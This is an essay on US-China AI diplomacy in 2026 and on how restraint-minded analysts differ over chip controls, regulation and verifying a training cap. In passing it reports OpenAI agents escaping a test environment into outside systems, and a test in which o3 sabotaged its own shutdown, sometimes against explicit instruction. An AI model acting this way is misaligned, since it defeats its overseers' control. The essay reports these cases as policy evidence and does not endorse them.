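Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) said he and Xi wanted a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), from Fudan University in Shanghai, said the visit had made discussion of AI more pragmatic. In the United States, the Reagan Foundation's *Slouching Toward Beijing* was less positive, finding "atmospherics rather than breakthroughs" on AI and most other subjects.

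By July, officials were planning AI talks for September, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading the American side. According to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, the consultant Paul Triolo expected the negotiators to try to agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model (one of the most capable). Since the two governments still have to define frontier models, they are a long way from agreeing to limit them.

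Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. AI is the seventh item in the official Chinese list of results, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The two countries agreed to set up an AI dialogue, with the next exchange in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Their militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

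The White House called the same talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general, including systems far short of superintelligence in the usual sense. The White House said Xi had agreed to use the term, according to *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026). The term in the Chinese list is just "AI".

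The two governments' accounts differed more after the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story that cites no published text. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. The Xinhua report mentions neither military decisions nor an agreement on AI. Bessent may well have described the conversation accurately, since the pledge is close to Xi's public position. But Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points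 out that neither government has explained how the pledge would work.

The summits led to talks, a promised hotline and, according to an American official, a pledge. The chip dispute continued, and in the week of the Shenzhen meeting Washington made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips abroad. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What restrainers have said

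Defense Priorities responded on the day of the Shenzhen meeting with a statement by Jennifer Kavanagh on its website, headlined "Trump-Xi-Putin summit lays foundations for stability". The headline refers to a separate meeting that day, at which Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi. The three leaders issued a declaration that supported reducing nuclear risks but didn't mention the wars in Ukraine or Iran. Kurtenbach, Leung and Madhani (2026), in *Takeaways from the historic summit among Trump, Xi and Putin*, thought the three governments' accounts showed more symbolism than substance.

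Lyle Goldstein, Kavanagh's colleague, was also positive. A news story that week featured him under the headline "Why the Trump–Xi–Putin summit was worth it—despite the skeptics". In September, before Xi came to Washington, Goldstein had urged the two governments to build on their "constructive strategic stability" framework. These statements are best counted as support for talking to Beijing, since someone can favor this diplomacy and still reject a particular limit on AI.

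On a visit to Beijing in March 2025, Quincy's Jake Werner said it was "very important" for the United States and China to work together on AI's potential problems. He wanted a global framework to reduce the threats to humanity and to jobs, and he thought the United States should leave China more room to grow through technology. Dang (2025) reported these views in *Quincy researcher* for the Chinese state-owned China Daily, which had an obvious reason to publish an American who agreed with Beijing's call for global AI governance. The interview is good evidence of what Werner thinks, but it can't show that China would accept limits on itself.

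Werner gives some of the reasoning for this position in a 2023 Quincy paper on exclusion, arguing that competitors accept limits only when both gain from the wider system. By that reasoning, Washington shouldn't expect Beijing to restrict its own AI while American rules deny it chips. In 2026 Beijing agreed to an AI dialogue and a hotline even though the chip controls remained, but this is a weak test of the argument because neither requires Beijing to give up much. A proposed limit on Chinese models would be a better test.

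Cato's objections to chip controls don't show what its scholars would think of a treaty limiting AI. A libertarian could support selling chips to China and still oppose a cap on AI training, because enforcing one would mean government inspectors inside American companies.

Realism also gives restrainers reasons to doubt negotiated limits. John Mearsheimer argued in a 1994 article, "The False Promise of International Institutions", that institutions have little independent effect on how states behave, because states worry about cheating and about who gains more. A realist who applies this to AI would expect Beijing and Washington to keep only the promises that suit them anyway, though some of those would still be useful.

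### Hotlines and human control

Scott Singer, who co-directs the Carnegie Endowment's China AI Initiative, makes the best argument for a hotline in *The U.S. and China Don't Need an AI Grand Bargain* (Foreign Policy, 2026). He cites an incident in which OpenAI's agents worked together to break out of their testing environment and got into the internal systems of outside organisations. If one of those organisations had been a Chinese company, Beijing would have seen an intrusion from America and had to decide whether anybody had ordered it.

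With a hotline, Washington could quickly tell Beijing that an attack by American AI agents was an accident. But a government that had ordered the attack would say the same, so the call would help most if the Americans also sent evidence, such as records of what the agents had done. They might hesitate, because the records could reveal weaknesses in their systems.

A hotline also works only if the other side answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. Beijing has often withheld military contacts when it is angry, which is when a hotline matters most. The unfinished military memorandum could help if it commits both sides to keep talking during a crisis.

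Keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons is an even easier promise to make. Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use them. Neither government wants a machine to start a nuclear war, and few leaders would willingly hand over their most important decision. That makes the promise credible without inspections, but it also means the promise changes little.

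Bessent's version is broader because it covers all major military operations. Whether it restricts anything depends on the meaning of "major" and "involved". A general who approves a plan to send out a thousand drones is involved, even if the drones then choose their own targets. The planners of Replicator, the Pentagon's drone-swarm programme, could probably accept a pledge that required only the general's approval.

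A stricter rule requiring a person to approve each target would be harder to keep. An enemy can jam the radio link between a drone and its operator, so an army that insists on human approval may lose drones that could otherwise have continued their missions. Armies would be most tempted to drop the rule in wartime. Inspectors couldn't do much to enforce it, because whether a drone waits for approval might depend on a software setting that its owner could change after the inspection.

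### Sharing safety methods

Singer thinks the American debate is stuck between people who want a full treaty and people who think talks are useless unless China is desperate. He would start with narrow measures to prevent extreme risks, manage crises and develop verification tools. He argues that if an AI model helps terrorists make a deadly pathogen, it hardly matters whether the developer was in San Francisco or Hangzhou.

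Neither country can yet test with confidence whether a model is safe. Singer says Chinese testing is improving but still less mature than Western testing. He proposes technical exchanges in which the two sides compare general methods of testing more models for more kinds of danger, using AI to spot threats, and monitoring models so that they don't escape from a test. Americans could also explain how they decided who should have access to Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model.

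Deciding how much to share is difficult. Testers learn whether a model can help design a pathogen by trying hard to get it to do so, and a detailed account of how they succeeded also shows how to misuse the model. Singer would therefore keep those methods, and ways around safeguards, out of the talks. He would also leave out the details of how companies build their models.

China would probably learn more from these exchanges than the United States would, because its testing is further behind. But Americans also benefit if Chinese developers become more careful, since a dangerous model released in China can harm people anywhere. Someone who sees every Chinese gain as an American loss will still object. The argument from shared benefit suits restrainers, who want Washington to judge an agreement by whether it makes Americans safer.

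### Could anyone verify a cap on training?

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Michaela Dodge and Michael Hochberg (2026) reject negotiated limits altogether. They wrote the paper for the National Institute for Public Policy, a hawkish think tank in Virginia where Dodge is a scholar. Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They expect China to support AI treaties for two reasons. American courts would make American companies obey, while the Communist Party would let Chinese companies cheat. Slowing everyone down would also help China catch up, since it is behind in the best models and chips.

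Dodge and Hochberg argue that verification would not work for AI because it is software. Inspectors can count missiles, but they would have nothing to see when someone switches an AI model from drafting a legal brief to drafting a phishing campaign. The important factors are how chips are used, the learned numbers that make up a model, and the people and electricity behind them. Dodge and Hochberg say that none of these are "amenable to inspections or ceilings".

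The largest training runs are hard to hide because they need huge numbers of chips and enough electricity for a city. The size of a run is the number of chips multiplied by each chip's speed and the length of the run. If 100,000 chips each perform 400 trillion calculations a second for 90 days, they perform about 3 × 10^26 calculations in total. A treaty could set a limit below that number.

Developers could still evade the limit. They could do the same work with half as many chips in 180 days or, with more trouble, divide it among several smaller sites. Besides counting chips, inspectors would need to know whether the chips were training a new model or answering customers' questions, and checking this might mean looking closely enough to learn the company's secrets. Better training methods would also weaken the limit. If they doubled what a developer gets from each calculation, a model that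 once needed a run twice the permitted size would become legal. The two governments would have to keep lowering the limit and agree on how fast.

Whether such a deal could last depends partly on how much a country could gain by cheating, because larger gains require better inspections to deter it. Suppose keeping the deal is worth 4 units to each country, and a country that cheats gets 10 if nobody notices and loses 2 if inspectors catch it. Cheating is then worthwhile only if the chance of getting caught is below 50 percent, so mediocre inspections might be enough to deter it. But if secret training could produce a decisive strategic advantage worth 100 units, inspectors would need about a 94 percent chance of catching it.

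Inspections could work even if they took a while to detect cheating. A country that hides a training run for three months gets a head start, but it still has to turn that lead into weapons or defences, and the other country can resume training as soon as it learns of the cheating. A delay would matter more if AI had begun to speed up its own development, because three months might then bring as much progress as a year or more does now.

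Dodge and Hochberg also argue from history. They say other countries knew that Germany was breaking the disarmament terms of the Treaty of Versailles but lacked the will to respond, which would mean that enforcement failed even though verification worked. They cite the Soviet record of cheating too. Biological weapons are probably the closest parallel to AI, since laboratories use much of the same equipment for medicine. The Soviet Union signed a ban on them in 1972 that provided for no routine inspections, then secretly ran a huge programme. By contrast, American and Soviet inspectors watched the destruction of nearly 2,700 missiles under a 1987 treaty, which lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew and accused Russia of breaking it.

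Some of Dodge and Hochberg's evidence also weakens the policy they prefer, which is to deny China as much of the technology as possible. To show how hard enforcement is, they cite the alleged diversion of servers with restricted Nvidia chips through Singapore, and a Reuters review that found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking restricted chips through cloud services. These are also leaks in chip controls. They think stricter policing could close them, but better tracking of chips would also make a training cap easier to verify. Export controls do have one advantage over a treaty, because Washington can impose them without China's agreement.

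Dodge and Hochberg disclose that Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the section that contains the verification argument, and that its ideas came from a conversation between Claude and one of them. The same section reports a May 2025 test by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged it in 7 of 100. Dodge and Hochberg take this as a sign that controlling the spread of such systems is extremely important. But if AI models may resist their own developers, China's leaders have as much to fear from them as America's do. That gives even a government that expects to be cheated on other things a reason to cooperate.

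They conclude that the United States should go "as quickly as possible" to keep its technical lead and its "escalation dominance", meaning the ability to win at every level of a conflict. Restrainers would expect China to speed up in response. Singer's proposal to invest in verification tools is a less risky way to reduce the danger, because the tools would be useful even if the two countries never agreed on a cap, and neither government could safely accept a cap without them.

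Washington would have more to offer if it negotiated soon, while China still wants what export controls keep from it. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the West's hold on the technology behind advanced chips has a half-life of five to ten years, and they want to use that time to pull further ahead. A restrainer could accept the same estimates but try to trade some of the controls for AI limits that inspectors can check.

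## Where do restrainers disagree with one another?

Restrainers all reject liberal hegemony, but they disagree on questions such as how much to fear a powerful China, how far governments should control companies, and whether AI is dangerous in itself. A deal that gave China more chips in return for limits on AI would probably split them. A follower of John Mearsheimer would first ask whether the deal made China stronger. A libertarian would dislike the government inspectors it needed. Jake Werner of the Quincy Institute already wants Washington to leave China more room to grow through technology.

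### How much does a powerful China matter?

In *The Inevitable Rivalry*, Mearsheimer (2021) argued that the United States should have begun holding China back as soon as the Cold War ended. America no longer needed China's help against the Soviet Union, and he thought China, with nearly five times as many people, would build a formidable military once it grew rich. Instead, Washington gave China good trade terms and let it join the World Trade Organization in 2001. He wrote that the government should have "strictly controlled the export of sophisticated U.S. technologies", and he thought such controls would have worked best in the 1990s and early 2000s, when Chinese companies mostly copied Western technology.

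Mearsheimer has kept to this view. In a lecture in Athens, *Why Realism Explains Contemporary Geopolitical Developments Better Than Alternative Theories* (Mearsheimer, 2026), he recalled that his advice in those years was to "keep China as weak as possible". In an interview for the Oxford Political Review, *This is an issue that makes me very nervous* (Chau and Wang, 2023), he said that it made perfect sense for China to want to dominate Asia, and that from America's perspective this was "completely unacceptable".

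He overstates how freely technology flowed to China in the 1990s. Washington limited exports of powerful computers throughout the decade, and in 1999 it put commercial satellites under its rules for arms exports. China grew quickly anyway. He concedes that American policy could have delayed and weakened China's rise as a great power but not prevented it.

By his own reasoning, the case for denying China technology is weaker today, because Chinese companies no longer just copy. Hedges (2026), in *What Will the Future Look Like in the New World Order*, recorded him saying in February that China can develop sophisticated technologies "better than we do". In 2021 he had already judged it "too late to do much about" China's rise. For the present, he advised keeping strong conventional forces in East Asia, reminding both sides of the danger of nuclear war, and agreeing on rules to prevent accidents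 at sea. But China is still behind in some fields, including AI chips, so his old argument may fit them better than most technologies.

In November 2026, *John Mearsheimer on Chips, China, and the Hawks* (Mearsheimer, 2026) summarised an interview about Jensen Huang's departure as head of Nvidia. By this account, Huang wanted to sell China high-end chips and said it didn't matter who won the AI race, but the hawks were determined that America should win it, and they prevailed. The summary endorses neither position. Nvidia soon rehired Huang at President Trump's request, and he was testifying in Congress by early December, according to *The Question Jensen Huang Brings Back to Washington* (The Long Game Podcast, 2026).

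Even someone who fully accepts Mearsheimer's theory needs to know how many chips Huawei can make before deciding whether America should sell chips to China. Suppose that selling a batch makes America 1 unit more powerful and China 3 units more powerful. A free trader would see a gain for both countries, but Mearsheimer cares about relative power, so he would see America's lead shrink by 2 units. (He used this reasoning in 2021, when he said Washington should have imposed harsher trade terms on China even at some cost to Americans, because China would have lost far more.) But if Huawei would supply chips worth 2 units whenever Nvidia couldn't, refusing the sale would also shrink the lead by 2 units, so America would gain nothing by refusing. If Huawei could supply only half a unit, refusing would shrink the lead by only half a unit.

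Another part of Mearsheimer's thinking favours selling chips to China. In a January interview, Mearsheimer and Jeremić (2026) discussed the separation of high-tech supply chains. Mearsheimer didn't mention chips or AI, but he said America's dependence on Chinese rare earths had forced Trump to back down over tariffs. That supports the argument for keeping China dependent on American chips. He also said economic ties do little to cause or prevent war. Dale Copeland would worry much more about how a chip ban affects Chinese expectations.

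Stephen Walt often writes with Mearsheimer but has a different theory of what frightens states. Mearsheimer, who served in Air Force intelligence, told his Athens audience that analysts could count Soviet missiles and submarines but never agreed on Soviet intentions. He concludes that states have to judge each other by their capabilities. In his 1987 book *The Origins of Alliances*, Walt argued that states respond to threats, which depend on a country's apparent intentions and distance as well as its strength. On Walt's theory, China and America could each become less frightening by behaving better. In a 2023 column for Foreign Policy, "Stop Worrying About Chinese Hegemony in Asia", he wrote that a Chinese bid to dominate the region would probably fail.

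Mearsheimer's method is hard to apply to AI, because nobody can count a model's abilities the way analysts counted submarines. Developers are often unsure what their own models can do, and a government knows even less about a rival's secret models. If neither government can see the other's intentions or capabilities, his theory predicts that both will be more afraid. Walt's would too, unless the two governments found other ways to reassure each other.

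Werner disagrees with Mearsheimer about what causes the rivalry. Mearsheimer calls great-power politics a zero-sum game and says clever policy can't remove the cause. Werner thinks the two countries accepted limits on their competition when both gained from a wider system, and could do so again. RAND's *Shaping China's Ambitions* (2022), a reply to Mearsheimer from outside the restraint school, likewise defends building a shared order as a reasonable way to pursue security. It adds that governments can't adjust trade, investment and research ties "like a thermostat", because too many domestic interests depend on them. The repeated reversals since 2025 over Nvidia's sales to China suggest this is right.

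These theories lead to different expectations of diplomacy. Just before the November summit in Shenzhen, Mearsheimer doubted that Trump, Xi and Putin would decide anything important. Jennifer Kavanagh of Defense Priorities credited the same meeting with laying foundations for stability. The vague results so far fit his forecast better, but it will take more than a few weeks to tell whether she is right.

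Mearsheimer and Defense Priorities disagree mostly about facts. Christopher McCallion, a fellow there, thinks no single state is likely to dominate Eurasia. In 2021 Mearsheimer wrote that China was about 70 percent as wealthy as the United States, and that by 2050 it would have about 3.7 times as many people. If the average Chinese person then earned half as much as the average American, China's economy would be about 1.8 times the size of America's. But in 2024 the average Chinese income was about a sixth of the average American income at market exchange rates. If that ratio held, China's economy would be about 60 percent as large as America's, even with his population figure. China's population has also been shrinking since 2022. The forecast of a Chinese hegemon therefore depends heavily on China's income per head roughly tripling relative to America's.

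Restrainers also disagree about Taiwan. Mearsheimer thinks the island has great strategic importance for containing China. Kavanagh and Marschik think the United States has limited stakes in a war to defend it, and they expect such a war to be immensely expensive and have a limited chance of success. They think it might do American security more harm than good.

Elbridge Colby, the prioritizer, shares Mearsheimer's aim. In his 2021 book *The Strategy of Denial*, he argued that China could come to dominate Asia by subduing its neighbours one at a time, and could then set the terms on which Americans traded with the world's largest economic region. He wanted a coalition strong enough to defeat each attempt, beginning with one against Taiwan. Mearsheimer has moved closer to Colby in one respect. In the January interview, he judged American policy on Ukraine largely by its effect on the contest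 with China, and complained that it had driven Russia to side with China.

Colby's case rests on armed forces and geography, so prioritizers can't derive an AI policy directly from it. Washington can block a chip sale without taking troops away from any other region. But if better AI would help China land an army on Taiwan, it would make Colby's plan harder to carry out, which is a reason to restrict chip sales. Kavanagh could accept the same military forecast and conclude that the United States has more reason to stay out of a war over Taiwan, because it would be less likely to win.

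### Should the government regulate AI companies?

The clearest ideological split is over domestic regulation. The Responsible Statecraft column on AI lobbying ends by calling for bold action now. It relies on the Collingridge dilemma, from David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology*. As the columnist describes it, governments can regulate a young technology fairly easily but struggle to do so once the economy depends on it.

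The other half of Collingridge's dilemma is that while a technology is young and easiest to change, people can't foresee what harm it will do. The columnist worries about acting too late, while libertarians fear acting before anyone knows what the problem is. Collingridge recommended choices that people could easily reverse if they turned out badly. That would count against a large permanent agency, but also against putting a dangerous model on the internet, because nobody can recall it.

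The Responsible Statecraft columnist singled out Meta for recklessly publishing its advanced models, and pointed out that users stripped the safety restrictions from one of them within days. Jennifer Huddleston, who works on technology policy at the Cato Institute, views such releases more favourably. In *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat*, Huddleston (2026) warns that policies that stop competitive open models from developing in the United States would harm the American industry's "global competitiveness".

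Huddleston's argument has become stronger in one way since the column appeared, because the best open-weight models are now Chinese and an American ban would leave them available. A ban would therefore protect Americans only if it blocked a model more dangerous than those already online. It could still do so, because the best unreleased American models are better than any model available for download.

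Cato's writers are open to some federal rules. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a Cato post about Senator Maria Cantwell's proposed framework for the most advanced AI, Londoño (2026) wrote that a federal law could help consumers and companies if it replaced the various state laws. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written after the November elections, Londoño (2026) observed that members of the new Congress wanted heavy-handed rules but would have to get them past a president who preferred lighter ones. He hoped the result would be a modest law that dealt with the main concerns.

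Some of Cato's writing is about how regulators would use their power. *A Constitutional Yellow Light on a FINRA for AI* (Frazier 2026) considers an AI regulator modeled on FINRA, a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under a federal agency's supervision. Kevin Frazier would limit new AI governance to clear market failures that hold back research or adoption, and to cases where legal uncertainty prevents important development. That would exclude much of what the Responsible Statecraft columnist wants, because a company that cuts its safety team to ship a product sooner may be speeding up adoption.

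Juan Londoño (2026), in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, also wants guardrails on the government, which he considers "equally as urgent" as those on AI companies. He argues that Washington can punish these companies with few clear limits on its power, which puts constitutionally protected expression at risk. The White House had shown the reach of that power in June by putting export controls on America's leading model. Quincy's William Hartung and Michael Brenes worry about nearly the opposite, that AI and weapons companies will capture the government. They want Congress to make defence start-ups reveal their investors.

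Both dangers can exist together. A company whose product the president can ban has good reason to offer political help in return for being spared. A disclosure rule for defence start-ups and a legal limit on arbitrary bans would both make that bargain harder. Cato and Quincy writers could support each other's remedy even if they never agreed on how much safety testing to require.

Cato's scholars use competition to argue for light rules, though more cautiously than the industry does. Huddleston refers to global competitiveness, and her colleague Matthew Mittelsteadt warns that chip controls would cut American research. Neither argument requires China to be a military threat. An American firm can also lose customers to a friendly country, and a free-market scholar would object to that just as much.

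Even so, their argument fits poorly with restraint. A restrainer would ask what America would lose by coming second. If the answer is sales, Congress can weigh lost sales against safer products, as it does for cars and medicines. The Responsible Statecraft column quotes Helen Toner, an AI policy expert, as saying that a "groundless sense of anxiety" about China shouldn't decide how America regulates AI. Cato scholars could avoid that objection by opposing a rule solely for its costs to Americans, as they often do.

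### Who should pay for chip factories?

Restrainers disagree about trade with China, the economic policy that did most to make it a rival. Defense Priorities and Cato both favour free trade, whereas Mearsheimer thinks opening trade with China may have been the worst strategic blunder any country has made in recent history.

Mearsheimer also wanted the government to do more at home. In his 2021 essay he said it could have funded enough research to keep America's lead in the most advanced technologies, and discouraged manufacturers from moving abroad. That amounts to industrial policy, in which a government uses subsidies, tariffs or orders to build up chosen industries. He was again thinking of relative power, since less efficient American factories may leave the United States poorer but still safer if Chinese ones never get built.

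In the 2021 paper *Questioning Industrial Policy*, Scott Lincicome of Cato and Huan Zhu argued against this kind of policy, saying that officials don't know enough to pick the right industries and that lobbying often decides who gets the money. A year later, Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act, which provided $39 billion in grants for chip factories and a 25 percent tax credit for investing in them.

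The evidence so far partly supports both sides. TSMC won a grant of up to $6.6 billion for its factories in Arizona. It had announced the first of them in May 2020, more than two years before the law passed, so the grant can't explain the original decision, but it may explain why the company later expanded its plans. Intel also won a large grant and still ran into serious trouble.

McCallion and Kavanagh want American chip factories for a different reason, which is to reduce the pressure to fight for Taiwan. By McCallion's figures, a war over Taiwan would cost America more than $1 trillion, so the $39 billion in grants would be worth paying if they lowered the chance of America joining it by four percentage points. Lincicome could accept this arithmetic but still doubt that the grants would have that effect, since packaging and many materials would still come from Taiwan.

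Werner's views on industrial policy don't fully match either side of this argument. He mainly objects to excluding China, which a grant for a factory in Ohio doesn't do. But companies that accepted CHIPS Act grants had to promise not to expand advanced chip production in China for ten years. By Werner's distinction, the grant counts as competition and the promise as exclusion. Denis Simon and Caroline Wagner want a similar balance in research ties.

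In August 2025 the Trump administration converted some of Intel's grants into stock, which gave the government about 10 percent of the company. Lincicome warned that Intel would start making decisions for political reasons. A government that owns part of a chipmaker may favour that company over its rivals when it awards contracts or writes tariffs, and the rivals can't do much about it.

Cato's lawyers and trade scholars have also attacked the government's share of Nvidia's sales to China, and other restrainers have their own reasons to care about it. When Washington collects 25 percent of the price of each H200, the Treasury gains from every licence the Commerce Department approves. Someone who wants to keep China weak should dislike that, because it rewards officials for allowing sales. A restrainer who favours more trade with China might welcome the sales but should doubt they will last,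 since an administration that treats its security rules as a source of income can change the price or cancel the deal.

### Is AI dangerous in itself?

Restrainers disagree about how dangerous AI is. Huddleston thinks people exaggerate the danger, and argues in *No, AI Is Not About to End the World* (2026) that there are better answers to worries about AI, which balance the risks without shutting down innovation. But Werner takes AI's threats to humanity and to jobs seriously, and the Responsible Statecraft columnist wanted Washington to heed experts who say the risks are real.

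The column says that companies in a hurry cause trouble by giving too little weight to warnings, even if no particular AI technology is fatally flawed. On that view, the same technology would be much safer if its developers took more time. The column also describes AI as an unusual security dilemma, because most of the breakthroughs come from companies that governments don't firmly control. Two governments that trusted each other completely would still have to slow down their own industries.

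Hartung and Brenes also doubt the technology, but because they expect AI weapons to disappoint the soldiers who use them, as earlier wonder weapons did. A targeting system that works badly can still kill the wrong people, and a general who believes the companies' claims may start a war he can't win. So a restrainer can consistently say that companies oversell AI and that it is dangerous.

Mittelsteadt objected to how the AI Diffusion Rule measured risk. The rule covered only models trained with more than a set amount of compute. He told Reason that no existing model had reached the threshold, and that a lot of training doesn't by itself make an AI intelligent or risky. He was right that compute is a crude measure of danger, but it can also understate the danger, because better training methods can produce a dangerous model that stays under the limit. This is an argument for testing what models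 can do. Such tests may be more intrusive than counting chips, so a libertarian has little reason to prefer them.

Events in 2026, such as the break-out by OpenAI's agents and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, have made it harder to treat AI as an ordinary technology. Huddleston could correctly say that none of them brought the world close to ending. But her claim that better solutions exist needs evidence that those solutions work, and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment reports that neither America nor China can yet test with confidence whether a model is safe. The evidence supports taking the danger seriously, though it doesn't show how likely a catastrophe is.

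In his public remarks, Mearsheimer treats technology as a source of national power, and he has not said whether AI might escape its makers' control. The nearest guide is his 2023 answer to the Oxford editors, who asked whether America and China could work together on climate change. He talked about the balance of power and said the two countries were destined to compete. If he thought about AI the same way, he would expect even a shared danger to produce little cooperation. But American and Soviet leaders agreed to limit nuclear weapons during their rivalry, and he accepts that rivals can agree on rules to avoid accidents.

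### What would change their minds?

One way to tell whether restrainers disagree over theory, ideology or evidence is to ask whose views would change if the facts did. If China's economy stopped growing for twenty years, Mearsheimer would have much less to fear, and his advice on Asia would come close to McCallion's. The two therefore disagree largely about evidence. Werner's disagreement with Mearsheimer comes from theory. He thinks shutting out a strong country is more dangerous than shutting out a weak one, so a Chinese boom would not bring him closer to Mearsheimer's position.

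If researchers proved that chip controls had set Chinese AI back by five years, Mearsheimer's theory would support keeping the controls. Cato's trade scholars might concede the security benefit, but they would still want court review, time limits and a ban on selling exemptions, because they distrust official discretion regardless of what happens in China. This difference is ideological, as is most of the disagreement over regulation and subsidies.

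Ideology affects how much evidence each side asks for in the dispute over AI's dangers, even though this dispute should be the easiest to settle with evidence. People who expect regulators to do harm will want strong proof of danger before giving them power, while people who expect companies to hide their mistakes will want strong proof of safety before trusting them. Both could read the same test results as support for their views.

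The table gives the positions of individual writers because none of the three institutions has a single position. A dash means that the writer's works discussed above don't cover the subject, though the writer may have addressed it elsewhere.

| | China's power | AI regulation | Trade and industrial policy | Is AI dangerous in itself? | Chip controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Quincy Institute** | Werner: leave China room to grow and rebuild shared interests | A Responsible Statecraft columnist wants strong rules soon; Brenes and Hartung want defence start-ups to disclose investors | Werner opposes shutting China out of industries; Simon and Wagner want mostly open research | Werner sees threats to humanity and jobs; Brenes and Hartung think sellers exaggerate what AI weapons can do | Werner: they leave gaps and provoke Beijing |
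| **Cato Institute** | Packard and Lincicome: outcompete China through openness and work with allies | Huddleston, Londoño and Frazier: light or narrow rules | Lincicome: against subsidies and state ownership | Huddleston: the alarm is exaggerated | Packard and Lincicome: only narrow controls, with allies and legal safeguards |
| **Defense Priorities** | McCallion: no state is likely to dominate Eurasia; Kavanagh: stay out of a war over Taiwan | No published position found | Mission statement favours free trade; McCallion and Kavanagh want more chip factories at home | No published position found | Little published; McCallion relies on Western control of key machines in a crisis |
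| **Mearsheimer** | The United States must stop China from dominating Asia | No published position found | Wishes Washington had restricted trade with China, funded research and kept factories at home | No published position found | Wanted strict technology controls in the 1990s; takes no side in his November 2026 summary |
| **Walt** | A Chinese bid to dominate Asia would probably fail | – | With Mearsheimer in 2016, counted research as a source of national power | – | – |
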